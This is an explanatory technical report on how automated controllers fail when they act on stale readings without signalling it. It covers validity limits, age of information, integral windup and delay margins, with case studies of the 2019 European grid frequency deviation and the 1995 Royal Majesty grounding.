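# Acting on stale inputs without signalling staleness in automated control systems

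## What is a stale input, and what counts as signalling it?

A stale input is a reading, cached record or stored fact that an automated controller keeps using after it has stopped describing the world. The problem can arise wherever a machine acts on measurements, such as an autopilot steering by a position, a thermostat heating a room, or a program choosing which server takes the next request. The controller can calculate correctly and still act wrongly because the number it started from is no longer true. An old number usually has the same units, format and plausible size as a new one, so it doesn't look faulty.

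Engineers describe such systems as control loops. A sensor measures the process being controlled, such as a ship's course or the level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target and picks a command, and an actuator (a rudder, a valve, a motor) carries it out. The sensor then measures the result and sends it back to the controller, which engineers call feedback. Many loops also have an operator, a person who sets the target, watches a display and can take over.

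A controller acts on a model of the process that it has built from feedback, not on the process itself. This idea is central to the systems-theoretic account of accidents that MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson presents in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on her method, states that accidents often occur when the process model is incorrect. This applies whether the model is a few variables in a program or an operator's mental picture of the process. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, labels the process model "beliefs" and gives the example of a spacecraft lander. Vibration from the deploying legs produced a touchdown indication in mid-air, so the computer's model changed to "on the ground" and the computer disabled the thrusters.

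A stale input is correct when it arrives, but the process then changes while the model stays the same. The resulting mismatch is harder to notice than the one in the lander, whose feedback was false when it arrived.

### Data age and the three times

Data age is the current time minus the time of measurement. If a sensor sampled a tank level at 12:00:00 and it is now 12:00:10, the data age is ten seconds, regardless of what happened to the reading in transit.

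People and programs often count from some other moment, because a displayed value has at least three times: when the sensor measured the quantity, when the message arrived, and when the screen drew it. Suppose the tank reading sits in a queue, arrives at 12:00:08, and appears on a screen that redraws at 12:00:10. A program that counts from receipt gets an age of two seconds, and an operator who watches the screen refresh sees something brand new. A network can deliver one message every second, perfectly on schedule, with ten-hour-old content in each of them. (The age figure on some cockpit weather images has a similar flaw, since it counts from the assembly of the picture and not from the radar scans inside it.)

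A sensor's timestamp shows how old a reading is only if sender and receiver share a clock. Without a shared clock, as Lee notes in *Real-Time Entities and Images* (2010), the receiver cannot interpret the sender's timestamp and treats the time of arrival as the time of observation, ignoring any delay between them. The sender can partly correct for this by including the interval between sampling and transmission, so that the receiver at least knows the delay on the sender's side.

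A value also keeps ageing after the controller reads it. Kopetz and Steiner (2024), in *Temporal Consistency of Data and Information in Cyber-Physical Systems*, add up the delays from the sensor, the computation and the actuator. In their example, a car is travelling at 25 m/s towards a rock 100 m away. The computer calculates that a deceleration of 3.125 m/s² will stop the car just in time, which is correct for the moment of measurement. But the calculation takes one second, and by then the rock is 75 m away. The car brakes as instructed and hits the rock at about 45 km/h. If the computer first projects the distance forward to 75 m, it calculates a deceleration of 4.167 m/s² and the car stops in time.

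A value's age alone doesn't determine whether it is usable. Both inputs in the previous example were a second old, but the distance was wrong by 25 m, while the speed was still right because it was constant.

### The validity limit

What settles it is how far the quantity could have moved. Let E be the largest error the decision can tolerate, and R the fastest credible rate at which the quantity changes. After a seconds the true value can have drifted from the reading by at most R × a. Keeping that drift within E requires

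a ≤ E / R

and E / R is the validity limit, the greatest data age at which the value is still accurate enough for the decision that uses it. A reading older than that is stale.

If a vehicle is closing on an obstacle at 20 m/s and its controller can tolerate a 2 m error in the distance, the age limit for a distance reading is 2 / 20 = 0.1 s. If a room's temperature changes by at most 0.01 °C per second and its thermostat can tolerate a 0.5 °C error, the age limit for a temperature reading is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 s. A ten-second-old reading is therefore recent enough for the thermostat, but its age is 100 times the vehicle controller's limit.

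Inputs to a single machine can go stale at very different rates. *Real-Time System Modeling 2*, a set of lecture slides by Kopetz and Puschner (2024), lists four inputs to the ignition timing of a car engine. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, a piston position that must be accurate to 0.1 degree stays valid for about 3 microseconds. The accelerator pedal position stays valid for 10 milliseconds, the engine load for 20 milliseconds, and the oil temperature for 6 seconds, about two million times as long as the piston position. A single timeout for all four would be too long for the piston position or far too short for the oil temperature.

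E must cover the sensor's own error as well as any drift since the reading. If the distance sensor in the road example can be wrong by 0.5 m when fresh, only 1.5 m remains for drift and the limit falls to 0.075 s. R is a judgement about how fast the measured quantity changes, and is probably easier to get wrong than E. If somebody opens a window in January and the room starts losing 0.05 °C per second, the thermostat's limit falls from 50 s to 10 s, and the thermostat cannot detect this from the old reading.

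Some quantities change abruptly instead of drifting. Course slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2010) give the length of the yellow phase as an upper bound on how long the observation "the traffic light is green" stays accurate. The light may turn yellow an instant after the driver looks, but it can't turn red until the yellow phase ends. Many stored facts change without an intermediate phase like this. A customer's address becomes wrong on the day of the move, and no rate of change will predict that day. "Stale" therefore has a second meaning. A value is also stale once a known change in the world has made it out of date, however recent the value is. If an operator closes a valve, a one-second-old record that the valve is open is already stale.

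A stale reading can still be correct. If conditions in the room hold steady for an hour, an hour-old reading will be right, but the controller has no grounds for relying on it.

### Temporal accuracy and age of information

Two research fields have formalized these ideas. Research on real-time computers uses the term temporal accuracy, which *The Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz and Bauer) traces to earlier work by Kopetz and Kim. *Time-Triggered Real-Time Computing* (Kopetz, 2002) defines the term by distinguishing an observation from an image. An observation consists of a name, a value and a time, such as "valve A was at 75 degrees at 10:42", and it remains true forever. An image is the computer's current picture of the valve. It is temporally accurate only while the time since the observation is shorter than an accuracy interval, d_acc, which depends on how fast the quantity can change.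 This report calls d_acc the validity limit.

Kopetz and Puschner's slides also give a slightly different definition, under which an image is accurate if it matches some value that the quantity had within the last d_acc. The hour-old reading of a steady room passes that test. The definition is sensible for an engineer analysing a system from outside, but a controller in operation can't apply it because it doesn't have the true recent values to compare with the old one, so it can only use the reading's age.

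Network researchers arrived at a related measure from the other direction, by asking how well a communication system keeps a distant monitor up to date. *The Age of Information* (2016) defines the age at time t as

Δ(t) = t − u(t)

where u(t) is the timestamp of the most recent update the monitor has received. The "age of information" is the average of Δ(t). Plotted over time, the age climbs by one second per second and drops whenever a fresher update arrives, though only as far as that update's own delay.

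Age differs from both transmission rate and delay. A sensor that transmits as fast as it can makes full use of the network, but its messages may pile up in a queue, so that the monitor receives many updates that are already old. A sensor that reports once an hour leaves the monitor with data that are half an hour old on average, even if each report arrives within ten milliseconds. When several updates are waiting, sending the newest first reduces age the most, and if each update describes the full current state, the older ones need not be sent.

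Average age is the wrong measure for a safety limit. If the room sensor reports every 60 seconds and each report takes 2 seconds to arrive, the reading's age rises from 2 to 62 seconds and averages 32. That average is within the 50-second limit, yet the thermostat uses a stale value for the last 12 seconds of every cycle. Costa, Codreanu and Ephremides (2015), in *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management*, proposed measuring "peak age", the age just before a new update arrives, which would show when the limit is exceeded. Under Kopetz and Puschner's equivalent rule for controllers, software may safely read a stored value at any moment only if the validity limit exceeds the delay plus the update period. If the limit exceeds the delay but not that sum, the software has to time its reading or estimate the present value.

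Researchers have since connected age to sampling, estimation and control, and *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys this work. Age is still measured in seconds, and whether 32 seconds is good or bad depends on E and R, which come from the application.

### Five ways for a value to be old

Both measures also depend on a timestamp that records when the measurement was actually taken, but some kinds of stale data arrive with a recent timestamp.

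| Form | What reaches the controller | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen value | New messages from a sensor whose output has stopped following the quantity | Ice blocks an altimeter's pressure port, and the altitude reading stays put while the aircraft climbs |
| Held or cached value | The last good value, which software reuses because nothing newer came or because a stored copy was quicker to fetch | A car in a convoy goes on using the leader's last transmitted speed after the radio link drops |
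| Delayed value | A genuine reading that arrives late | A tank level waits eight seconds in a queue |
| Extrapolated value | An estimate that software computes from an old reading and an assumed rate of change | A navigation unit without a satellite signal advances the ship's last known position by speed and heading |
| Replayed value | Old readings that re-enter the stream as if they were current | An intruder records an hour of normal readings and feeds them back to the control room |

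Holt and Calhoun's *Stale Data Analysis in Intelligent Transportation Platooning Models* defines stale data as sensor data that are not up to date, and it studies staleness in the form of a held value. In its simulation of four cars driving in a line 20 m apart, the first follower's controller had to use the last valid velocity for ten seconds, as it would after a sensor failure or an attack on the radio link. Engineers call this practice hold-last-value, and systems often do it by design to keep operating through brief gaps in the data.

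Extrapolation is also a deliberate practice, and it rescued the car in front of the rock, where the projection covered one second at a known speed. Sailors call the same method dead reckoning. Over many hours, a small unmeasured drift can put a ship miles from its computed position, as happened to the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995 after its GPS receiver lost the satellite signal. An extrapolated position keeps moving in a believable way, so it can look more like a live reading than a frozen position does.

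The error in a stale reading behaves differently from the errors in noisy or biased data. Noisy readings scatter around the true value, so averaging many of them helps, but averaging repeated copies of a stale reading does not. Biased readings are off by a roughly constant amount but still rise and fall with the quantity, and recalibration can remove the offset. The error in a frozen or held value depends on how the process has changed since the reading was taken. It is zero while the process is steady, so a test at constant conditions will miss it. It appears only when something changes, which is usually when an accurate reading matters most. Missing data are easier to detect because an empty field is hard to mistake for a measurement, but software often fills the gap with the last value, which turns the missing reading into a stale one. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides list missing feedback,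 feedback delays and measurement inaccuracies as separate flaws in a control loop, a useful distinction because the remedy for one may not fix another.

### Who receives the signal

A system can signal staleness to the controller, to a monitor or to a person. The controller might receive a validity flag, a marker sent with the value that indicates whether the controller can rely on it. A staleness monitor checks data age and rejects or marks values that are too old. It may run inside the controller or on a separate machine. A person gets a symbol on a display, a changed colour or an alarm.

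Each of these is a separate path that somebody has to build. A flag in a message does nothing if the receiving software never reads that field. A monitor can write "sensor timeout" to a log file every second while the controller steers by the held value. An operator may have seen the alarm and know that a reading is dead, but the automatic valve will keep responding to that reading until somebody switches the valve to manual.

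A timestamp can signal staleness only if some part of the system subtracts it from the current time and compares the result with a validity limit. A missing message can also serve as a warning, but only to a receiver that knows when the message was due.

Kopetz gives an example in which every component except the faulty one receives the warning. In a car with electronic brakes, four computers, one at each wheel, exchange messages and divide the braking force among themselves. Suppose the outgoing link from the right rear computer fails. The other three stop receiving its messages, treat it as failed and divide the braking force among their own wheels. The right rear computer still receives every message from the others, so it detects no fault and keeps braking according to the old division of force.

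A silent failure is one that produces no alarm and no visible change for the controller or the operator. A fault can therefore be recorded elsewhere in the system and still be silent. A warning counts only if it reaches the person or system about to act on the value, in a form that the recipient uses, before the action takes effect.

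## What does a control loop do when a measurement stops updating?

When a measurement stops updating, the controller keeps issuing commands without receiving their results. Its behavior then depends mostly on how far the frozen reading is from the target. If the two differ, the controller pushes the actuator steadily in one direction until it reaches its limit. If they match, the actuator stays where it is, even if the process changes.

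### A frozen error

A proportional-integral controller, a common type in industry, can produce both outcomes. Let the error e be the target minus the reading. The controller's output is

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e dt

where Kp and Ki are constants, called gains, that an engineer chooses. The proportional term, Kp·e, responds to the present error, so twice the error gives twice the correction. Used alone, it usually leaves a small error behind, because the correction vanishes as the error does. The integral term removes that leftover by adding up the error over time. It keeps changing while any error remains and stops changing only when the error is zero.

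This works only if the error responds to the correction. If the measured error freezes at e, the output after t seconds is

u = Kp·e + Ki·e·t

plus whatever the integral term had accumulated before the freeze. The proportional part stays constant and the integral part grows in a straight line until the actuator saturates, which means that it reaches the end of its range.

Suppose a tank has an inlet valve, a target level of 50%, and a level reading frozen at 49%. Ki is 0.02, in percent of valve travel per percent of error per second. The one-percent error opens the valve by 0.02% every second, or 72% in an hour. If the valve was 28% open when the reading froze, it is fully open an hour later. Kp doesn't affect this movement because its contribution stays constant.

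How quickly the tank overflows depends on the plumbing. Suppose inflow matched outflow when the measurement froze, and each further percent of valve opening adds 1% of the tank's volume per hour. The level then rises from 49% to 85% in the first hour, and the tank overflows about 12 minutes later, with the display still reading 49%.

The size and sign of the frozen error depend largely on chance. A reading frozen at 45% would open the valve five times as fast, and one frozen at 51% would close it and let the tank run low. In either case the controller speeds up the change in the level. An engineer who bases the validity limit, E / R, on records of normal operation will therefore probably set R too low, because a working controller was holding the level steady in those records.

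The freeze can also do harm after it ends. A simple controller keeps adding to its integral term after the valve is fully open, which is called integral windup. When the reading starts updating again, the controller has to subtract the surplus before the valve begins to close. Many controllers cap the integral term to prevent windup, which speeds up the recovery but doesn't stop the valve from opening fully during the freeze.

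### A reading frozen at the target

If the reading freezes at exactly 50%, the error stays at zero, neither term changes, and the valve never moves. If consumers downstream then draw less water and the tank gains 2% of its volume an hour, the half-full tank overflows after 50 / 2 = 25 hours.

This overflow takes much longer, but it is harder to notice. When the reading was stuck at 49%, an operator could see the valve continuing to open while the displayed level stayed the same. A reading stuck at 50% matches the target, so the valve stays still and the loop looks like a well-tuned one with little to correct.

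Sensors that fail at random moments will probably freeze close to the target more often than far from it, because a good controller keeps its reading close most of the time. A reading stuck at 49.95% would open the valve by only 3.6% of its travel in an hour, which an operator could easily take for a normal adjustment.

### Why delay is a different problem

A delayed reading still follows the process, so the loop keeps working, but its corrections come late. The controller keeps opening the valve after the level has risen past the target, then keeps closing it after the level has fallen back below. With enough delay, these swings grow instead of dying out.

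Engineers work out how much delay is too much by following an oscillation round the loop. A delay of τ seconds leaves the oscillation's size unchanged but shifts it later in its cycle by an angle ωτ, called the phase lag, where ω is the frequency in radians per second (a full cycle is 2π radians, or 360°). The course notes *Delay and delay margin* show that this lag rises in proportion to frequency, without limit. A half-second delay adds about 3° of lag to an oscillation at 0.1 rad/s, which takes about a minute per cycle, and about 57° to one at 2 rad/s, which takes about three seconds.

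Lag becomes dangerous at 180°, where a correction that should oppose the oscillation reinforces it. Whether the oscillation then grows depends on the loop's gain at that frequency, the factor by which the oscillation is larger or smaller after one trip round. Two quantities describe how close a loop is to this point:

- The gain crossover frequency is the frequency at which the loop's gain is exactly 1, so that an oscillation returns at the same size.
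- The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop can take at that frequency before the total reaches 180°. *Stability margins*, from the same course, calculates it as 180° plus the loop's phase there, which is a negative number. A phase of −135° therefore leaves a margin of 45°.

The greatest extra delay that the loop can tolerate, its delay margin, is the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency. For a phase margin of 45° at 1 rad/s,

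delay margin = (π/4) / 1 ≈ 0.79 s

With 0.7 s of added delay the swings still die out, though slowly. With 0.9 s they grow.

A faster control loop tolerates less delay. In a worked example in *Delay and delay margin*, a loop with a phase margin of 100° at 0.5 rad/s tolerates 3.49 s of delay before becoming unstable. Raising the controller's gain tenfold moves the crossover to 5 rad/s and cuts the phase margin to 85°, which reduces the tolerable delay to 0.296 s. A loop whose gain stays below 1 at every frequency has an infinite delay margin, so no delay will make it unstable, but it corrects errors only weakly.

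The delay margin therefore limits data age separately from the validity limit, and the stricter of the two has to apply. A temperature that is 20 seconds old may be accurate enough for a thermostat's decision but too old for a loop with a delay margin of 10 seconds.

It doesn't, however, show how long a loop can run on a frozen reading. Excessive delay makes the process oscillate, and an operator can see the oscillation in the measurement, though somewhat late. When the reading is frozen, the process drifts or runs away while the recorded value stays constant, so no oscillation appears in the data.

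### A ten-second freeze in a line of cars

Holt and Calhoun simulated a convoy in which the lead vehicle sets the pace and each follower's controller adjusts speed and throttle to keep its distance. Halfway through a run of 100 time-steps, they froze the first follower's velocity reading for ten seconds, then let it resume. They compared the result with a fault-free run.

The largest effect was on the first follower's relative position, whose error peaked at ten times the value in the fault-free run. Its velocity error peaked at about the fault-free velocity. When the signal returned, the velocity swung rapidly as the controller corrected an error that had built up for ten seconds. The disturbance spread to the vehicles behind, but it shrank from each vehicle to the next and eventually died out in all of them.

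The loop recovered, but on a road a spacing error can cause a crash before it fades. Holt and Calhoun list collisions among the effects of stale data in their conclusion, but their results are error curves and don't describe a particular crash. The factor of ten is a ratio to the fault-free value at the same moment, so it doesn't translate directly into metres. It also comes from a simple linear model, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, whereas real cars have limits on how hard they can brake and accelerate. I take the pattern (a large error close to the fault, fading with time and distance) more seriously than the number.

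Holt and Calhoun also tested which inputs had the most influence, using a two-vehicle version of the model and nine of its 21 parameters, since the full analysis would have taken weeks of computing. Most variables depended mainly on their own previous value, which the loop feeds back, so Holt and Calhoun conclude that designers should protect these values from going stale. For the leader's acceleration and the first follower's throttle, they also recommend protecting the commands that set the leader's speed.

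### The European grid, 9–11 January 2019

In January 2019 a frozen measurement misled a controller in the European power grid for 44 hours. The grid of continental Europe connects 26 countries at one shared frequency, nominally 50 Hz. The frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption. Companies called transmission system operators run the high-voltage network, and each uses a load-frequency controller to keep its own area in balance. The controller calculates

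control error = (measured exchange − scheduled exchange) + K × frequency deviation

as ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) sets out. (ENTSO-E is the association of these operators.) The exchange is the net power that leaves the area over tie lines, the lines that cross its border. If an area exports 200 MW more than planned while the frequency is exactly 50 Hz, its control error is +200 MW and the controller lowers generation.

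K, in megawatts per hertz, represents how strongly the area responds to a change in frequency. If a power station fails in a neighbouring country and the frequency drops, generators in the area automatically raise their output, so the area's exports exceed the schedule. The K term is then negative and roughly cancels the extra exports, so the controller leaves the higher output in place.

A wrong exchange reading in one area affects the whole grid. Actual exchanges and scheduled exchanges each add up to zero across the grid, because one area's export is another's import. If one controller balances its area around a false reading, the missing power therefore shows up as a deviation in the shared frequency. ENTSO-E puts the total K at about 30,000 MW/Hz, so an error of 600 MW shifts the frequency by about 0.02 Hz.

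#### The freeze

At 13:25 on 9 January, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations*, a telecommunication line failed between the substations of St. Peter in Austria and Simbach in Germany. The line carried measurements from four tie lines to a control centre of the German operator TenneT. The equipment sent a new value only when the measurement changed, so a dead line looked the same as a steady power flow. TenneT's controller kept the last value it had, an export of 723 MW. (Holding a lost signal is a design choice, and so is setting it to zero. Both carry risks.)

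The reading was correct when it froze. German wind farms were producing 34 GW, and much of that power was flowing south. By the next day wind output had fallen to as little as 4 GW. Exports over the four lines shrank and then reversed, until up to 330 MW was flowing in from Austria. The controller still used the frozen export reading of 723 MW, so the error reached about 1,000 MW. It calculated a surplus that didn't exist and cut generation. This created a real shortage, while the controller's figures showed the system in balance. TenneT also passed the frozen values to Amprion, another German operator, which used them to calculate the control error for Germany as a whole and got the same false result.

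The valve in the tank example ran to the end of its travel, but TenneT's controller stopped earlier because only part of its input had frozen. Readings from TenneT's other tie lines were still updating, so the calculated error shrank as the controller cut generation, and the controller stopped when that error reached zero. It had settled at the wrong balance, and none of its own values indicated a problem.

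Between the failure and its repair, the frequency was on average 30 mHz too low, and at times 60 mHz. The operators' procedure for detecting long-lasting deviations had no criterion for those below 50 mHz. Clocks that keep time by the grid frequency were 14 seconds slow on 9 January and 84 seconds slow by the morning of 11 January.

#### The search

Amprion, which also monitors frequency for the northern part of the continental grid, noticed the deviation at about 10:00 on 10 January, more than 20 hours after it began. Amprion and Swissgrid, which does the same for the south, added up the control errors of all the operators. The sum was slightly positive, which implied a surplus, but the frequency was low, so at least one operator had to be using wrong data. They could not tell from the sum which one it was.

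At 17:00 TenneT checked the inputs to its controller at Amprion's request. Each tie line had a main value and a backup value, and the two agreed because TenneT's equipment had copied both from the same frozen signal. At 23:00 TenneT phoned its neighbours to compare power flows line by line. Those figures also agreed, because TenneT was reading them from a separate measurement system that still worked. Neither check compared the frozen values with working measurements, so neither could have revealed the error. EU rules require each operator to monitor the quality of its control-error calculation in real time and to act on a miscalculation.

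#### The drop

Between those two checks, the frequency fell to its lowest value since 2006. Europe's power markets trade electricity in fixed blocks of time, so power stations change their output in steps when a new block begins, while demand changes gradually. On a winter evening, when demand is falling, generation drops abruptly on the hour and the frequency dips until demand catches up. ENTSO-E calls these dips, and the corresponding peaks, deterministic frequency deviations because they recur at the same times and in the same way.

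At 21:00 on 10 January, such a dip began when the frequency was already about 60 mHz low. By the time it reached 49.808 Hz at 21:02, generators across the continent had activated almost all of their automatic reserve. The French operator RTE automatically cut supply to industrial consumers, as its contracts with them allow, which reduced demand by 1,250 MW within five seconds and by 1,700 MW after thirty. Amprion disconnected another 124 MW of contracted load at 21:06. The Serbian operator EMS had noticed the low frequency and kept running a 300 MW pumped-storage generating unit that it had planned to disconnect. The frequency was back within 50 mHz of normal in less than eight minutes.

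ENTSO-E told the public that the security of supply "was never endangered" and that the grid had been in the alert range for nine seconds. The alert state begins only after the frequency has been more than 100 mHz off for five minutes, so the frequency was off by that much for five minutes and nine seconds that evening. ENTSO-E's technical report, however, concludes that the grid, with its reserve nearly used up, could not have withstood another large disturbance without further measures such as cutting off more consumers.

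Five operators agreed during the night that each would activate another 200 MW if the frequency fell sharply again. At 08:00 on 11 January TenneT began comparing its controller's inputs with flow values from other measuring points. It found the mismatch and corrected it at 09:37.

### The dispute over the cause

ENTSO-E's explanation changed during the investigation. On 16 January, ENTSO-E (2019) stated that the mismeasurement "cannot explain the frequency drop". A day later, Swissgrid's *Causes of frequency drop of 10 January still under investigation* (2019) made the weaker claim that it could not explain the "entire" drop. By May, ENTSO-E attributed the event to two coinciding deviations, one from the frozen measurement and the other from the schedule change. Three of the five recommendations in its technical report concerned schedule changes.

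Eurelectric (2019), which represents the European electricity industry, disagreed. In slides for a stakeholder meeting that July, it argued that the frozen measurements "were the actual cause of the issue" and that the schedule change had only aggravated it. It was puzzled that ENTSO-E proposed so little to prevent frozen measurements and worried that market participants would bear the cost of the wrong remedy. Both sides had a stake, since the faulty measurement belonged to a member of ENTSO-E and new market rules would affect Eurelectric's members.

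The numbers support part of each position. The frequency fell 192 mHz below normal, to 49.808 Hz, and ENTSO-E attributes about 60 mHz of that to the long-lasting deviation. That leaves roughly 130 mHz for the schedule change, which would have been a large dip but not a record, since a schedule change in February 2018 had produced one of 168 mHz. The 60 mHz deviation alone would not have caused an emergency either, and the frequency fell as far as it did only because both happened together.

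The frozen measurement may account for only part of the 60 mHz deviation. The technical report uses a total K of 27,000 MW/Hz, at which an error of 1,000 MW produces a deviation of about 37 mHz. A persistent shortfall in the area covering Serbia, North Macedonia and Montenegro, averaging 83 MW, adds about 3 mHz. The remaining 20 mHz presumably came from other imbalances, or from the grid responding less strongly than usual.

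Eurelectric has a point that the frozen measurement set this evening apart, since schedule changes disturb the frequency every day. But ENTSO-E also had good reason to worry about schedule changes. On 24 January, two weeks after TenneT's repair, a schedule change pushed the frequency 173 mHz above normal with no frozen measurement involved. Fixing both problems seems better justified than fixing either alone. If the 60 mHz offset had coincided with the February 2018 dip, adding the two gives a deviation of 228 mHz, which is beyond the 200 mHz limit for the emergency state.

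The operators have since acted on both. ENTSO-E describes alarms for tie-line readings that stay unchanged for too long, among other checks. Trading in 15-minute blocks began on 1 October 2025. It makes the steps in generation smaller, and ENTSO-E had listed it as a possible remedy in 2019. Deterministic deviations were still on the agenda at the committee meeting recorded in ENTSO-E's *35rd SO ESC Minutes*.

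## Why do warnings about stale data fail to reach the controller?

When the line from Austria failed in 2019, the equipment produced no warning, so TenneT's controller received none. Other systems can signal that data is stale, but their controllers still act on it. The warning may be in a field that the receiving software doesn't read, or a fault may disable the part that should raise the alarm.

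### The Royal Majesty: a flag that the autopilot did not read

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left St. George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, in calm seas and clear weather. It was about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. Nobody was hurt, but NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts the cost at about $7 million, of which $2 million was damage and $5 million lost revenue. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

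The ship's autopilot, a NACOS 25 made by STN Atlas, was following a programmed track and correcting for wind and current using positions from a Raytheon GPS receiver. The cable from the receiver's antenna lay unprotected on the roof of the bridge, where crew members sometimes walked, and somebody had painted over it at least twice. At some point the cable separated from its connector, for reasons the NTSB could not establish.

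The ship's bell log, an automatic record of engine settings, course and speed, shows that satellite data first dropped out at 12:52, which was 52 minutes after departure. The data returned briefly at 13:09 and disappeared for good at 13:11.

The receiver then switched to dead reckoning from the ship's speed log and gyrocompass, and no longer accounted for wind and sea pushing the ship sideways. An east-northeasterly wind averaging about 16 knots carried the ship steadily west-southwest of its track. It drifted 17 miles in 33 hours, an average rate R of roughly 950 m per hour. The crew had set the autopilot to tolerate a position error E of 200 m, so the position was stale after about 13 minutes.

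#### What each maker expected

The receiver signalled the change in four ways. It chirped for one second, showed "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) and "DR" on its small screen, changed the status bits in its messages from valid to invalid, and closed a switch that could trigger an external alarm. The installer had not connected an alarm. Only the status bits reached the autopilot, which STN Atlas had not programmed to read them.

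Both makers worked from NMEA 0183, a data format published by the US National Marine Electronics Association. Each message carries a code for the kind of device that sent it, such as GP for a GPS receiver. Another message could report which positioning system a combined receiver was using, but dead reckoning was not among the options. Raytheon therefore used the GP code in both GPS and dead-reckoning modes and relied on the status bits to distinguish them. It assumed that any equipment receiving GP messages would check those bits.

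STN Atlas assumed that a GP message always contained a satellite position, and that a receiver without one would leave the position fields empty. This was a reasonable reading of the format, since most message types had no status field and empty fields were the most common way to mark missing data. STN Atlas had also prepared for other signs of failure, but the Raytheon receiver gave none.

| Sign that the satellite position is lost | Did the receiver give it? | Programmed response of the autopilot |
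|---|---|---|
| Status bits set to "invalid" | Yes | None |
| Empty position fields | No, it filled them with dead-reckoned positions | Switch to its own dead reckoning and highlight this on every display |
| No further messages | No, it kept transmitting | The same |
| A separate proprietary status message | No | The same |
| A latitude and longitude that stop changing | No, the calculated position kept moving | Sound the position alarm |

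A simpler receiver would have been safer on this ship. If it had stopped sending positions or repeated its last one, the autopilot would have alerted the crew. Instead, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, the automatic fallback Majesty Cruise Line had chosen, which left no sign of failure that the autopilot could detect.

Raytheon designed the receiver in the mid to late 1980s as a stand-alone device. A navigator reading positions from its screen would have seen "DR", for dead reckoning. Once the receiver fed an autopilot, the autopilot received the position in a message but did not receive the warning on the screen. STN Atlas said that during the ship's construction it learned that Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, would back up the GPS, but that nobody told it the receiver would switch to dead reckoning.

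The NTSB accepted that the gap in the format had led the two companies to different designs. But it concluded that STN Atlas should have made the autopilot read the status bits, because the company claimed compatibility with the format and could have done so. It wanted Raytheon to label such receivers as combined instruments and report their current mode. It also asked the standards bodies to provide an explicit way of marking dead-reckoned positions.

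Each product could have passed its own maker's tests, because the fault existed only in the connection between them. An installer could probably have found it by unplugging the antenna and watching what the autopilot did. The NTSB recommended a more formal check, a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work through the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. If the first analysis had not covered all the connected devices, the NTSB wanted a second one after the builder had settled on the final set.

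#### Why the cross-checks agreed

The autopilot continuously compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if the two were more than 200 m apart. This test was useful while the receiver had satellites. After the receiver changed modes, both positions came from the same speed log and gyrocompass, so they drifted away from the ship's true position together and the alarm stayed silent. A second alarm compared the GPS position with the programmed track, but it could not detect the drift because the autopilot was steering to keep that same position on the track.

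The hourly chart plots that the officers made on the master's orders had the same weakness. The officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots matched the autopilot's display without independently confirming the ship's position.

The Loran-C receiver was independent of the GPS receiver, and after the grounding it showed the ship's correct position. It sent positions to the autopilot throughout the voyage, but the autopilot used one source at a time and could not compare them. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on 10 June and that the Loran-C position was about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because at 19:20 the ship passed 1.5 miles from what was probably a buoy 17 miles west of its intended track, so at 18:00 it must already have been about 14 miles west of that track. The NTSB concluded that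 the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

The depth sounder could also have exposed the error. The officers normally set its alarm to sound when there was less than 3 m of water under the keel, but somebody had left it at 0 m, the setting used in port to stop it sounding continuously. At the normal setting, the alarm might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

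The clearest evidence was in the bell log, which took its speed readings from the GPS receiver. From 13:11 on 9 June until the ship reached Boston on 12 June, every speed it recorded was 12.7 knots, including during the almost full day the ship spent aground. A flatline test on these readings would have exposed the fault early in the voyage, but the log was only a printed record on the back wall of the bridge.

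#### What the officers saw

The officer on watch sat at a central console whose radar screen showed the planned route and the ship's position on it. The display did not change noticeably when the system switched from satellite positions to calculated ones. The GPS receiver was in the chart room behind the console, where an officer would probably miss its one-second chirp. The watch officers all testified that they knew what SOL and DR meant and had not seen either during their watches, although the letters must have been in front of them whenever they copied down the coordinates.

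The crew had learned from earlier GPS trouble to rely on different warning signs. When the signal was poor, the calculated position jumped about, the radar map moved erratically and the position alarm usually sounded. They called this "chopping". None of it happened on this voyage, so they probably saw no reason to doubt the GPS. The NTSB compared their reliance on these signs to what the researchers Wiener and Curry called a primary/backup inversion, in which people stop watching the main indicator and wait for the backup alarm.

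As the ship neared land, the officers also had evidence from outside the bridge:

- At about 18:45 the chief officer detected a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck, and he did not confirm it by sight.
- The second officer never saw the next buoy in the lanes. He told the master that he had, and explained later that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".
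- Lookouts reported red lights to port, which were on Nantucket, and later blue and white water directly ahead. The second officer acknowledged both reports and did nothing.

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first, then the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. None of the officers had served on a ship with an integrated bridge before. The second officer had received three weeks of on-the-job training, and the cruise line had not bought the courses that STN Atlas offered.

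The emphasis on the officers seems fair for the last few hours, when they had buoys, lights and breaking water to go by, but less fair for the day before, when the ship was in open ocean and they had little besides two small abbreviations and a second receiver to alert them. The NTSB itself cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring automated systems. STN Atlas's own manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in supervising a system that worked faultlessly, and proposed automating that supervision as the next stage of development.

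The NTSB called the result a "silent" failure with a single cause. It concluded that a connected external alarm, or a chirp that continued until someone switched it off, would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda. After the accident, STN Atlas began updating its interfaces and took steps to exclude receivers with a dead-reckoning mode from its systems.

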